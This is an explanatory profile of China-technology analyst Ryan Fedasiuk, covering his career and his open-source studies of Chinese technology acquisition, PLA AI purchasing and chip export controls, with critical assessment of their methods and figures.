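# Ryan Fedasiuk: career and main publications, from Georgetown's CSET to CNAS, the US State Department and AEI

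## Education, early posts and the order of his career

Ryan Fedasiuk is an American analyst of Chinese technology and military power. He is a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a centre-right think tank in Washington, and an adjunct assistant professor at Georgetown University. Before that he worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and advised the US State Department on China from 2022 to 2024.

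His reputation rests mainly on his work at CSET using purchasing notices that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had posted publicly. From these, he and his colleagues worked out what artificial intelligence (AI) the PLA buys and whose chips it relies on. The notices are closer to actual purchases than officers' speeches and journal articles, which show what a military would like to have, because a unit or defence company posts a notice when it wants to buy something specific. The Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and the Associated Press have featured his investigations, according to his biography at the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' association.

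### From Russian missiles to Chinese technology

Fedasiuk took a bachelor's degree in international studies at American University in Washington, where he also learned Russian. He then took a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown and studied Chinese there. CSET's *Ryan Fedasiuk*, its page on him as a former staff member, gives this outline, as do the other full biographies. None of them includes the year of either degree or his level of Chinese, and they list the language alongside the master's degree, not as part of it. His job at CSET did involve Chinese documents, since the page lists a brief that used Chinese-language sources to examine the China Scholarship Council, the main body through which Beijing awards scholarships.

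Fedasiuk began with the Russian language and with Russia as a subject. Before CSET he worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large Washington think tank, at the Arms Control Association, and at the Council on Foreign Relations, mostly on aerospace and nuclear issues. In announcing his appointment, CNAS (2022) also listed the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance as a former employer. Later biographies omit it, perhaps only to save space. The Alliance campaigns for missile defences and the Arms Control Association for agreements that limit weapons. The two often disagree, so his list of employers is a poor guide to what he thought.

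In *U.S. Missile Defense and the Theater-Strategic Nexus*, an article from October 2018, Fedasiuk challenged a plan that the Pentagon was then preparing. "Theater" defences protect troops and allies in one region, while "strategic" defences protect the homeland against intercontinental missiles. Leaks about the coming Missile Defense Review suggested that the Pentagon wanted to treat the two separately. It would counter Russian and Chinese missiles in Europe and Asia, but it would not try to stop Russia's long-range arsenal, because Russia can add warheads and decoys far more cheaply than the United States can add interceptors. Washington broadly agreed that a shield against the whole arsenal was impossible.

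Fedasiuk listed three things the Missile Defense Agency might do under such a plan. It might use Aegis Ashore, the land-based version of a naval missile-defence system, to stop intercontinental missiles as well. It might send Germany batteries of THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles late in their flight. Or it might put PAC-3 interceptors, which belong to the Patriot system, in Lithuania and Estonia. He thought the Pentagon was wrong to believe it could counter Russian missiles selectively in this way. An Aegis Ashore battery that can stop an intercontinental missile, for example, is hard to pass off as a purely regional defence. On this question he was closer to supporters of arms control. The summary CSIS printed with the article described a strategy of giving up arms control for coercive diplomacy as "bound to backfire", because Russia might respond with strategic weapons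 that the Pentagon had neither the means nor the intention to counter.

His role at CSIS is less certain. Its aerospace programme files the article under an "internship" tag, and the full text ran in a CSIS journal intended, according to *New Perspectives in Foreign Policy Issue 15, Spring 2018*, to give young professionals a forum. Both details are consistent with an internship but don't prove one, and his biographies say only that he worked there. They give no dates for any of the four early jobs and may not list them in the order he held them.

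The Council on Foreign Relations was both Fedasiuk's employer and a publisher of his work. In June 2021 it published his article on Chinese internet trolls. CSET's *China's Internet Trolls Go Global* (2021), a short notice of that article, introduces him as a CSET author, so he wrote the article as an outside contributor, some time after his job at the Council had ended.

### CSET and open-source research

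CSET is a policy research centre at Georgetown that studies what AI and other new technologies mean for national security. Georgetown launched it in 2019, and the earliest dated item on Fedasiuk's page there is *Agile Alliances*, a February 2020 report on working with allied countries on AI. He therefore started between the centre's launch and that month, but the exact date is unclear.

He was a research analyst on CSET's staff, where he worked on military uses of AI, the position of US forces in East Asia, and how China obtains foreign technology and tries to sway opinion abroad. China replaced missiles as his main subject at this point, though the sources don't include a reason. CSET credits him as a coauthor of two books from the academic publisher Routledge, *China's Quest for Foreign Technology* (2020) and *Chinese Power and Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

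Nearly all of this was open-source research, meaning analysis of material that anyone may lawfully read. Fedasiuk worked mostly from Chinese-language documents. The studies listed on his CSET page draw on, among other sources, budget reports from government bodies and universities, scholarly papers by authors at China's security forces, official reports filed by science diplomats, and the PLA's purchasing records.

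The researcher first guesses where an activity that its participants don't advertise would leave public records. A military laboratory that wants servers, for instance, may post a notice to find a supplier. The researcher then gathers as many such documents as possible, preferably before anyone takes them down, translates them, and sorts them all by the same written rules. A claim about "most contracts" then rests on a count rather than a few striking examples, and other researchers can check it against the same documents.

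This method is limited because governments choose what they publish, and researchers usually can't measure what was held back. Each study that counts public contracts therefore needs to show how well they represent all contracts. Opening a foreign military's website from an office computer may also leave a trace of the visit, and Fedasiuk's CSET page includes a guide to collecting open-source information securely. He now teaches these methods in Georgetown's Security Studies Program, and his own master's degree is in security studies.

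### Two posts at once

Fedasiuk was still working at CSET when he joined CNAS, a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy. When CNAS announced his appointment on 14 March 2022, it wrote that he "also serves as a Research Analyst" at CSET. Later sources can give the impression that he had left CSET to join CNAS, because his *Foreign Policy* author page gives only the CNAS title and later biographies put CSET in the past tense while keeping CNAS in the present.

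Fedasiuk's CNAS post was an adjunct fellowship. An adjunct fellow sometimes writes and speaks under the think tank's name and provides expertise its staff lack, but earns a living elsewhere. The same announcement introduced two other adjuncts, both with main jobs outside CNAS. Sarah Smedley, who joined the Defense Program to work on wargames, was director of analysis at Govini, a software and data company. Cory Simpson, who joined the Technology and National Security Program along with Fedasiuk, was an executive vice president at the consultancy Resolute Strategic Services. Smedley and Simpson were adjunct senior fellows, one rank above Fedasiuk.

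His publications support this. *Silicon Twist*, the CSET report on how the PLA gets advanced chips, came out in June 2022, three months after the CNAS announcement. When CSET highlighted his interview about the report with the trade publication FedScoop, it still called him a research analyst.

That interview also helps to date his move to the State Department. The Federalist Society's biography lists his service there as 2022 to 2024 and credits him with helping to launch the Office of China Coordination, which the department opened in December 2022. If he was still at CSET in June and joined the department in time for the launch, he probably changed jobs in the second half of the year. A month or two of overlap would not be surprising, because he kept ties to both think tanks. CSET retained him as a non-resident fellow, a title for someone who works elsewhere, and CNAS put his adjunct post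 on leave.

He has also advised SandboxAQ, a quantum technology company, though no source gives dates for this role. The CNAS announcement of March 2022 doesn't mention it, but biographies from his State Department period do, so he may have started after that spring. This is weak evidence, because the press release could simply have left the role out.

### Where the biographies differ

By the time Fedasiuk joined AEI, several institutions had published descriptions of him, written at different times. These descriptions agree on the broad order of events but differ on three details.

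| Detail | CSET | CNAS page | Federalist Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian at American University | A minor | A minor | "International Studies and Russian language" |
| Rank at CSET | Research analyst, then non-resident senior research analyst | Research analyst | Senior research analyst |
| Role at the State Department | Public service fellow | China technology policy advisor | Advisor for U.S.-China bilateral affairs |

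The evidence better supports a minor in Russian than a full major. "A minor in Russian" is the more exact description, and a writer could easily shorten it to "International Studies and Russian language", but it is hard to see why anyone would turn a full major into a minor. CSET and CNAS agree on the minor, but they count as one source because CNAS's page on him, *Ryan Fedasiuk*, repeats most of the CSET text word for word.

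Fedasiuk was most likely a research analyst for his whole time in residence at CSET, including when he wrote the reports he is known for, and was promoted with the fellowship or just before it. CNAS in March 2022 and CSET that summer both listed him as a research analyst, and these sources from the time should outweigh the later Federalist Society biography. CSET itself uses "senior" only in the title he held while at the State Department. The Federalist Society, which notes that most people on its site supply their own biographies, would then be applying his highest CSET title to his earlier years there as well. This is common in CVs and changes nothing of substance.

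The State Department titles are harder to reconcile. CSET's "public service fellow" describes the arrangement that took him there and is compatible with the other two titles, since CNAS says that CSET's State Department Fellowship sponsored him. CNAS, writing while he was in government, lists a technology post, while the Federalist Society, writing afterwards, lists a bilateral one. The Free Press' author page, *Ryan Fedasiuk*, also dates from after his service and describes him as an adviser for bilateral affairs. He may have held the two jobs one after the other, or a single job may have had two names. The sources agree only that he was a State Department adviser on China from 2022 to 2024.

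In May 2026, CNAS's page still wrongly described Fedasiuk as "currently" serving at the State Department. According to the Federalist Society's biography, that service ended in 2024, and CEPA's *Ryan Fedasiuk*, a short profile at the Center for European Policy Analysis, lists him at AEI. CSET's page describes the fellowship in the past tense, but its next sentence still describes him as on leave from CNAS. It is unclear whether he returned from that leave or the adjunct post lapsed.

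The error matters more than a stale web page usually would, because a reader who trusts CNAS would think a serving official wrote his recent articles. A serving official normally needs clearance to publish. Fedasiuk wrote them as a think-tank fellow, free to tell an administration what to do, as he does in *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation*, which AEI carried in October 2026.

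## Research on how China acquires technology and influence abroad

Between 2020 and 2022, much of Fedasiuk's work at CSET examined how China obtains foreign technology and builds influence abroad through mostly legal means. Andrew Imbrie and Fedasiuk (2020) argued in *Untangling the Web* that Western intelligence agencies understand and monitor many of these methods poorly because they break no law or fall outside it. They recommended that the United States and its allies collect more data, warn researchers and coordinate how they screen investments. Fedasiuk's later studies supplied some of that data.

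### Professional associations

Since the 2000s Beijing has encouraged Chinese emigrants to help the country whether or not they return. Associations of engineers or medical researchers are an obvious way to reach them. In *Overseas Professionals and Technology Transfer to China* (2020), Fedasiuk and Emily Weinstein, also a research analyst at CSET, asked how many of these groups openly help send technology to China.

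Fedasiuk and Weinstein compiled a list of 208 associations, mostly from the members of two international federations and the contacts of a Chinese recruitment scheme, plus 50 groups they came across while searching. They then searched each group's "About Us" page for set phrases in Chinese and English. By this test, 126 groups (61%) advertised technology transfer. Of these, 102 offered to exchange technical information, 67 to bring scientists to China, and 27 to help with official talent plans, with some offering more than one. Fewer than a third of the 126 were in the United States. Fedasiuk and Weinstein estimated their membership at 145,000, out of a diaspora of at least 60 million.

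Fedasiuk and Weinstein also compared the Chinese and English versions of 53 websites. The English versions of 20 sites left out important passages, and 19 of the 20 groups behind those sites mentioned technology transfer only in Chinese. These omissions are the most suspicious thing the study found, although they allowed that hasty translation might be part of the explanation.

The 61% figure depends on a broad list of search terms. A page counted as advertising the return of scientists if it contained the phrase "overseas Chinese", which an emigrant group might use simply to describe itself. The list also causes a problem in the study's analysis of the united front, the network through which the Chinese Communist Party tries to win over or steer groups outside the party. Fedasiuk and Weinstein found that the United Front Work Department and the Overseas Chinese Affairs Office had praised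 43% of the groups that advertised technology transfer, compared with 29% of the rest. But "United Front" and "Overseas Chinese Affairs Office" were both search terms. A group that mentioned its dealings with either body would count as a technology-transfer group for that reason alone, and would also be more likely to be praised by them.

Fedasiuk and Weinstein also acknowledged that their sample might not represent all Chinese associations and that they couldn't tell which groups the party controlled. Members might not know what their association advertised, and many had good reasons to join, such as help against discrimination at work. Japanese and Israeli associations do similar things. The brief ends by calling for research into links between particular associations and China's military-civil fusion policy, which draws civilian companies and universities into defence work.

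Later studies of individual countries support the broader findings. In *CCP-linked professional associations in France and their role in technology transfer*, Bigey (2024) found extensive networks in French science with close links to the Chinese party-state.

### Science diplomats

An association that advertises technology transfer may never carry it out. In *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (2021), Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi tried to find out how often China gets the foreign technology it wants. They studied China's "science and technology diplomats", more than 140 officials whom the Ministry of Science and Technology stations in embassies and consulates. Anna Puglisi had been the US national counterintelligence officer for East Asia.

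These diplomats act as brokers for Chinese companies and laboratories seeking foreign technology. The company or laboratory fills in a form describing the technology it lacks and ticks a box if another country restricts its export. The diplomats look for foreigners who have the technology, often with help from diaspora associations, and introduce the two sides at "matchmaking" events. They also publish a monthly bulletin of "cooperation opportunities". Fedasiuk and colleagues examined all 642 entries from 2015 to 2020 and sorted them by industry.

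About 27% of the entries mentioned AI or machine learning. The largest group, with 190 projects, was biopharmaceuticals and medical devices. The paper gives this share as 25% of the total, although 190 of 642 is nearly 30%. Russia was the source of 112 projects, the United States of 77, Britain of 62 and Japan of 57. US allies accounted for more than 70%. The paper therefore urged Washington to coordinate with its allies, since American controls alone would miss most of what China was looking for.

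To measure the diplomats' success, the researchers picked 30 companies at random from the 2015 and 2016 entries. Fourteen had partnered with a Chinese firm or "otherwise exposed" their intellectual property, eight had not, and the other eight cases were unclear. The researchers concluded that the diplomats were largely successful.

The 14 cases don't support such a strong conclusion. Some are solid, such as a $30 million deal between Huadong Medicine in Hangzhou and an affiliate of a Canadian investment company, but others are weak. A British sensor firm made the list because the developer of its sensor took a job in Shenzhen as an e-commerce product manager. An Austrian firm had shown an aircraft concept in Shanghai in 2012, more than three years before the diplomats reported on it. A Chinese company bought Norway's Goodtech five days before the embassy filed its recommendation. Fedasiuk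 and colleagues acknowledged that some of the links to China came before the diplomats' reports, and suggested that diplomats might have published late or built on existing relationships. But they had no comparison group of similar companies that the diplomats never listed, and some of the 14 might have gone to China anyway.

The bulletin is much better evidence of what Beijing wanted than of what it could do, and the report calls it "a signal of intent, not capability". The Financial Times called the report "groundbreaking" in a notice that CSET reposted.

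Fedasiuk also wrote about allies in *China's Quest for Foreign Technology*, the first of two Routledge books he contributed to. He worked on one chapter, a survey of technology transfer in Europe, with Didi Kirsten Tatlow and the Berlin journalist Hinnerk Feldwisch-Drentrup. CSET calls him a "coauthor" of both books, but he was one of many contributors to the first, and CSET doesn't specify what he wrote in the second, *Chinese Power and Artificial Intelligence*.

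### Talent awards, scholarships and universities

Other CSET research was about people who might carry technology to China themselves. Fedasiuk's CSET profile lists two of these studies, but it also lists related work by colleagues, so he may not have written them.

CSET's *The Youth Thousand Talents Plan and China's Military* covers a Chinese programme that offered money and posts to scientists, most of them working abroad. The researchers found public lists of 3,586 winners from 2011 to 2018. About 300 of them (8%) had offers from 11 institutions in or close to the defence industry, and about 500 (14%) from laboratories of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Most of the rest were to go to civilian universities. Two thirds of the winners were working in the United States when they received the offer, so for Washington the loss of scientists was at least as big a problem as the programme's help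 to the PLA. The lists record offers and intended destinations, so they don't show how many people actually moved.

CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* used 2019 employment data from 45 elite Chinese universities to find out which ones supply graduates to the defence industry. State-owned defence companies hired about 6,000 graduates from 29 of them. Three quarters came from the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs directly. The great majority of civilian universities also had some connection to the defence industry. A visa ban based on any such connection would therefore cover nearly every Chinese university, while one based on the Seven Sons would cover the main suppliers.

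The same study identified 13 American technology companies, including Google, Intel and Microsoft, that set up training programmes with the Seven Sons in 2018 and 2019. Most of this work involved training teachers and designing courses in subjects such as machine learning and chip design, so a ban on students would not affect it.

In *The China Scholarship Council* (2020), Fedasiuk, the sole author, found that the Chinese government paid for about 65,000 Chinese students abroad in 2018, or 7% of the total. The council didn't publish figures by country. If the same share held in the United States, about 26,000 of the 370,000 Chinese students there had a scholarship. Even if every scholarship holder had studied there, the share would have been only 18%.

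The council's largest scheme for doctoral students requires them to work in China for at least two years afterwards. Each student must also name guarantors, who must repay the whole award plus penalties if the student does not return. Fedasiuk nonetheless recommended "a measured approach", partly because more than 85% of Chinese doctoral students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in the United States intended to stay. That figure is a good answer to the fear that Chinese students in general will take their skills home, but a weaker one for scholarship holders, because it covers all Chinese doctoral students in these fields and most Chinese students had no such contract.

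He was more concerned about the council's university exchange programmes. Of the 122 it approved in 2019, 15 involved Chinese institutions with links to the defence industry. The apparent foreign partners included Harvard and the University of Toronto, though he couldn't verify that the programmes had gone ahead.

### United front budgets and online commentators

In September 2020, *China Brief*, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, published Fedasiuk's *Putting Money in the Party's Mouth*, which CSET also carries in full. He added up more than 160 budget and expense reports from party and government bodies and arrived at a united front budget of over $2.6 billion for 2019, more than that of China's foreign ministry. Fedasiuk thought this budget suggested that united front work was not the ordinary exchange with foreigners that Chinese officials describe.

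About $585 million of this went to offices that deal with foreigners and overseas Chinese. Much of the rest paid for work inside China, including $903 million for the State Ethnic Affairs Commission. Fedasiuk called his total a minimum because the central United Front Work Department publishes no budget. But he counted the whole budget of each body he included, so the total also covers any routine administration. The $585 million is a better measure of spending on influence abroad, though it also includes ordinary tasks such as receiving foreign visitors.

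Researchers studying united front work overseas have since shifted their focus from budgets to organisations. In *Harnessing the People*, Yu (2026) identified more than 2,000 groups with united front ties in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany.

Fedasiuk's estimate of spending on internet censorship, $6.6 billion in 2020, is less reliable. He took average figures from 85 budget documents and multiplied them by the number of provinces, cities and counties in China. About three quarters of the result is police spending on "informatization construction", a budget line for information technology. He explains in the article, which CSET reposted, that such police systems can also handle licence plates and camera feeds.

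*A Different Kind of Army*, Fedasiuk's April 2021 article for the Jamestown Foundation, examines the people who post online for the Chinese Communist Party. Earlier research had put the number of paid commentators at about two million. Fedasiuk used documents from the Communist Youth League, the party's youth organisation, to count more than 20 million part-time volunteers in addition. The League had told its provincial branches in 2015 to recruit 10 million volunteers, including 3.8 million students. Zhejiang province went from 800 commentators in 2012 to over 500,000 in 2016.

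The figure of 20 million volunteers makes the effort sound larger than it is. Teams generally asked each volunteer for between one and 25 comments a month, and branches with a quota to fill have a reason to report high numbers. Fedasiuk found that the volunteers mostly worked on Chinese public opinion and that the party had used them "relatively sparingly" on foreign platforms, with poor results. Two months later, in *China's Internet Trolls Go Global*, he wrote that he still expected their attacks on foreign audiences to become larger and more frequent.

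### Screening and openness

In these studies Fedasiuk was most concerned about ties to defence-linked institutions and to the party's recruitment and united front bodies. He and Weinstein also spoke at a series of online events for researchers in India, Indonesia and elsewhere. According to CSET, they used these events to call for scientists to disclose their funding, for institutions to assess the risks of a partnership, and for limits on access to sensitive research. Fedasiuk also pointed out that scientists can transfer technology without leaving their jobs or moving country, so visa rules alone can't prevent it.

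In a 2020 opinion piece, Fedasiuk argued that Chinese offers to scientists were becoming more attractive and that the United States had to create more opportunities for scientists if it wanted to keep them.

Critics of screening think the United States has more to lose from suspicion than from openness. Simon (2026) argues in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, that America has been exceptionally good at attracting talented Chinese students, keeping many of them through their most productive years, and turning their work into American research and companies. Suspicion also harms individuals. China Research Center's *Scholars or Spies?* recounts how Emory University dismissed Li Xiaojiang and his wife Li Shihua in 2019 and closed their laboratory. They were American citizens of Chinese origin who had worked there for 23 years and were known internationally for research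 on Huntington's disease.

Zweig and Kang (2020) partly defend the Thousand Talents Program, arguing that its founder wanted to reverse a brain drain rather than steal technology, and that problems began in 2010, when China let participants hold posts in China and abroad at the same time. David Zweig also reviewed Fedasiuk and Weinstein's brief on associations.

American policy has moved towards more screening. In 2020 the first Trump administration barred graduate students with ties to Chinese defence universities. This kept out nearly 3,000 people, according to the hawkish Washington think tank FDD (2025). In May 2025 the State Department announced a plan to revoke Chinese students' visas, based partly on whether they studied in "critical" fields, which it didn't specify. *From PhD to PLA*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, calls for tighter eligibility rules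 and more vetting.

People can easily be accused of wrongdoing because of their ties to an institution. *These Chinese Researchers at U.S. Universities Have CCP Ties* (2026), an article in the conservative magazine The Federalist, discusses 21 researchers, 16 of whom had attended universities with links to the PLA or China's defence-industry regulator. It acknowledges that there is no evidence of espionage or illegal activity in any of the cases.

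Fedasiuk's own figures are a fair reply to suspicion of Chinese scholars as a group. Most Chinese students have no state scholarship, and most of the talent awards he and his CSET colleagues examined were for posts outside the defence industry. The figures are less useful for judging individuals, because nearly all of them describe institutions. A consulate that knows the Seven Sons supply the defence industry still can't tell whether a particular graduate will ever work for it. *Open Gates* (2021), published by the Washington research group C4ADS, sets out a method for identifying individual academics with defence ties, so that foreign universities could go on working with the others.

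## What the Chinese military's purchasing records showed

Fedasiuk's studies of associations, diplomats and universities traced how technology might reach the PLA. In 2021 and 2022 he examined what the PLA was ordering, using CSET's large collection of purchasing notices that military units and state-owned defence companies had posted in 2020. He and his coauthors first counted the AI contracts in the collection, then searched it for computer chips.

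### Counting the AI contracts

Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, started with 66,207 purchasing notices that appeared between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Many were enquiries or invitations to bid, which show what a unit wants to buy. 21,086 announced that a supplier had won an equipment contract. Of these, 18,354 were public and gave details such as the buyer and the winner. China classified the rest as confidential or secret.

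The researchers searched the 18,354 public awards for 14 terms, including "intelligent", "unmanned", "algorithm" and "learning", and got 523 hits. They checked these by hand and removed 180 that had no clear connection to AI, such as those for automatic drilling equipment, which left 343 contracts.

CSET gives the 343 contracts as 1.9% of public PLA contracts, based on 18,354 public awards. They equal only 0.5% of all 66,000 notices, but most of those notices were not contracts. In a 2021 opinion piece for Breaking Defense, Fedasiuk wrote that he and his coauthors had sifted through 21,000 contracts, a figure that includes the classified awards.

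The label "PLA contracts" is loose, because the PLA's five service branches awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354. State-owned defence companies and military research bodies awarded nearly all the others. The service branches awarded 188 of the 343 AI contracts, so AI made up 5% of their public purchases, compared with about 2% of all the contracts.

The researchers defined AI broadly, including off-the-shelf drones, automatic weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution. They acknowledged that they often couldn't tell whether an "intelligent" vehicle used machine learning or a person flew it by remote control.

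They sorted the contracts into seven uses by hand and checked the results with Elicit, a research tool built on the language model GPT-3. Elicit's labels matched theirs half the time at first and 62% of the time after they revised some labels, so the counts are approximate.

| Use | Contracts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | "Drone swarm targets" for the Ground Force |
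| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | Software for processing text in several languages |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | An "intelligent packaging system" for bullets |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | A drone that jams microwave signals |
| Simulation and training | 22 | A simulation service for the Naval Aviation University |
| Command and control | 15 | Decision software for battalion and company commanders |
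| Automated target recognition | 14 | A database for recognising targets at sea |
| Other | 41 | |

From these contracts and from Chinese military writing, Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that the PLA wanted AI to wear down the American advantage in undersea warfare and to jam American sensors and networks. The contracts provide little support for the undersea part, since only five were for autonomous underwater vehicles. The report's conclusion also describes information operations and electronic warfare as "a plurality" of the contracts, but by the report's own figures that category made up 8% and vehicles 35%. The small number of contracts for command and control is harder to interpret, because the researchers thought the PLA probably kept its most important projects of that kind secret.

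### The spending estimate

Only 205 of the 343 notices listed a price. Those prices totalled about $49 million, with an average of $240,000 and a maximum of $3 million. The researchers estimated annual spending from China's official defence budget instead of these prices. They assumed that 41% of the 2021 budget of $209 billion went on equipment, as in 2017, and multiplied the resulting $86 billion by 1.9% to get $1.6 billion.

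The estimate treats a share of contracts as a share of money, which works only if AI contracts cost about as much as other equipment contracts, but the equipment budget also pays for warships and missiles. If the unpriced AI contracts cost the same on average as the priced ones, and the eight months were typical, public AI contracts would total about $120 million a year, less than a tenth of the estimate.

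Fedasiuk and colleagues called $1.6 billion a minimum because their count excluded research budgets and secret programmes. The true figure may well be higher, but their calculation can't establish a minimum, so $1.6 billion is better treated as a guess at the order of magnitude.

They also judged that China was probably spending about as much on military AI as the United States, though their own figures suggest it was spending less. They put Chinese spending at between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion, counting autonomous vehicles as AI. The American estimates they cite come to between $2.5 billion and $4.8 billion when they also include autonomous systems, although a dollar buys more in China.

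### The suppliers

The records show more about who sells to the PLA. Of the 343 contracts, 331 named a supplier. There were 273 suppliers in all, and about 61% were private companies. Most of these companies had fewer than 50 employees, and two thirds had started since 2010.

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to encourage this kind of supply. Deng Xiaoping began a forerunner of the policy in 1978, when he encouraged military-linked state companies to make civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of his defence policy. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, trace this history but are unsure how much of the private sector's role is due to the policy. A start-up that already sells software to the police, for example, may sell to the military just to gain another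 customer.

Only 22 of the 273 suppliers, or 8%, were on the US export-control and sanctions lists that the researchers checked. That figure overstates how many had trouble buying American technology, because only the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts sales. The Treasury's list restricts investment, and the Pentagon's is mainly meant to warn Americans about companies with military ties.

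An unlisted company can also resell to a listed one. In August 2020, Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, a dealer in imported instruments, including American brands, won a contract to supply sensors to the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. The Pentagon lists that corporation as a Chinese military company, but the dealer was not on any US list.

A later CSET brief, to which Fedasiuk contributed, compared Chinese and American military AI purchases. According to CSET, universities won 14% of the Chinese contracts and 3% of the American ones. This makes the Chinese supply harder to cut off, because universities have many civilian reasons to buy advanced equipment. The researchers warned that the two countries organise their militaries and defence industries very differently, and that the pandemic had disrupted business during the months they studied.

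### Whose chips the PLA ordered

For CSET's June 2022 paper *Silicon Twist*, Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu searched the same records for AI chips, processors suited to training or running machine-learning systems. They found 24 public contracts for 97 chips that they could identify. Four American companies, Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, had designed nearly all of them, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea made them. The researchers found no orders for high-end AI chips designed by Huawei or other Chinese companies.

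Seven Chinese vendors won the contracts, and none of them appeared on a US end-user control list. Probably none of the 97 chips needed an export licence from any government. Most were graphics processors, which the United States did not then control, and its rule on military buyers did not cover chips shipped from factories abroad. American law therefore left this trade largely open, so the vendors had little need to smuggle.

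Ninety-seven chips would fit in about a dozen servers. The contracts are good evidence that the PLA could order American-designed chips through intermediaries, but not a good guide to how much computing power it had. CSET's summary describes them as proof that the Chinese military gains access to the chips this way, but an award notice shows only that a buyer chose a supplier. The chips may never have arrived or gone into use.

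The absence of secret purchases from the data most affects the finding about Chinese chips. eeNews Europe's *Beware an embargo on AI chips to China, says report* noted that classified records might show a different balance of Chinese and foreign chips. A unit with a sensitive project has reason both to hide its order and to avoid foreign hardware, so public notices could easily understate the PLA's use of Chinese designs.

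### Controlling buyers or controlling chips

An end-user control restricts sales to particular buyers, such as military units and their known suppliers, while letting American companies keep selling to the rest of China. Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu thought it would probably not work against the PLA. If Washington listed one small vendor, another could take its place, and regulators struggle to track chips after a sale. The PLA also buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies that acquire American chips themselves.

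They preferred a feature-based control, which restricts a chip based on its technical characteristics. A vendor then gains nothing by hiding its customer, because the rule applies to all buyers. They wanted Taiwan and South Korea to take part because most of the chips came from factories there. They also urged Washington to collect more open-source information on China's defence industry.

Export controls based on a chip's features also affect civilian buyers, and they become an embargo if officials set the threshold low and refuse every licence. Fedasiuk and his coauthors rejected a full embargo on AI chips because, according to CSET, it would alienate partners in the region and endanger the American chip industry in the long run. China accounted for about a quarter of the world's consumption of AI chips, and an embargo would have lost American designers billions of dollars a year.

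Supporters of an embargo can draw on Fedasiuk's findings. If any start-up or university may supply the PLA, separating civilian buyers from military ones makes little sense. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (2025) makes this case, treating any export of advanced AI chips to China as support for its military. The argument is strong on how technology spreads within China, but an embargo would still impose costs on American companies and allies.

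Others propose lifting the controls on advanced chips so that American firms stay competitive and Chinese customers stay reliant on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Steinfeld (2025) argues that controls burden American industry where it is strongest and give Chinese companies more reason to develop their own technology. Fedasiuk had doubted in 2022 that controls would add to that incentive, because Beijing was already investing hundreds of billions of dollars in its chip industry.

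He and his coauthors made recommendations, but they were unsure whether the United States should try to manage the PLA's access to chips at all. They called the question contentious and wrote that there were "too many unknown variables to answer confidently".

### The October 2022 rules and what followed

On 7 October 2022, four months after the brief, the US government introduced feature-based controls without first securing the allied agreement that Fedasiuk and his coauthors had wanted. The timing is not evidence that the brief influenced the controls.

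The rules set thresholds for a chip's total processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Gregory Allen told Congress that officials knew this would stop Nvidia from shipping its A100 and forthcoming H100 to China. They expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that stayed below one of the thresholds. But Nvidia could modify existing chips after manufacture, and it soon offered China the A800, a version of the A100 with slower connections to other chips.

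Washington tightened the controls in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but then began to allow more sales. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, and in December 2025 it opened a route to licences for the more powerful H200. Many in Congress wanted tighter controls. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of export-control bills. The Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that their chips stay in authorised places, was also going through Congress. CSET published a study of such location checks in September 2026. American policy in 2026 still depended on a chip's capabilities, but officials were allowing some sales above the old limits.

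Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* sets out three options for chips like the H20 and H200: ban them all, keep the current thresholds, or move to a sliding scale based on performance. Fixed thresholds go out of date as chips improve, which is a weakness of the approach Fedasiuk and his coauthors favoured. A Chatham House comment on Wired-Gov, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, argues that hardware controls will largely fail to slow Chinese AI because enforcement has gaps and progress no longer depends so heavily on hardware.

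### What later records show

Other CSET researchers have since repeated the work with more data. McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The average stated price was about $256,000, close to the 2020 figure. Companies that declared no state ownership made up nearly three quarters of the 338 organisations with at least two contracts, and most of them faced no US sanctions, according to CSET.

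But among those 338, state-owned enterprises won contracts worth $243 million, while companies without declared state ownership won $101 million. The 2021 report measured the private sector's role by counting suppliers and contracts. The old defence companies were still well ahead in contract value, at least in the later period.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. They found persistent interest in detecting American ships and submarines and in countering American satellites. This supports the reading of Chinese aims in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) better than that report's own few contracts did. Most of the requests had small budgets and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The researchers could not tell whether the projects had produced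 anything that worked. They also did not cite individual documents, which were sensitive and no longer online, so their work is harder for outsiders to check than *Harnessed Lightning*, whose contract data CSET put on GitHub.

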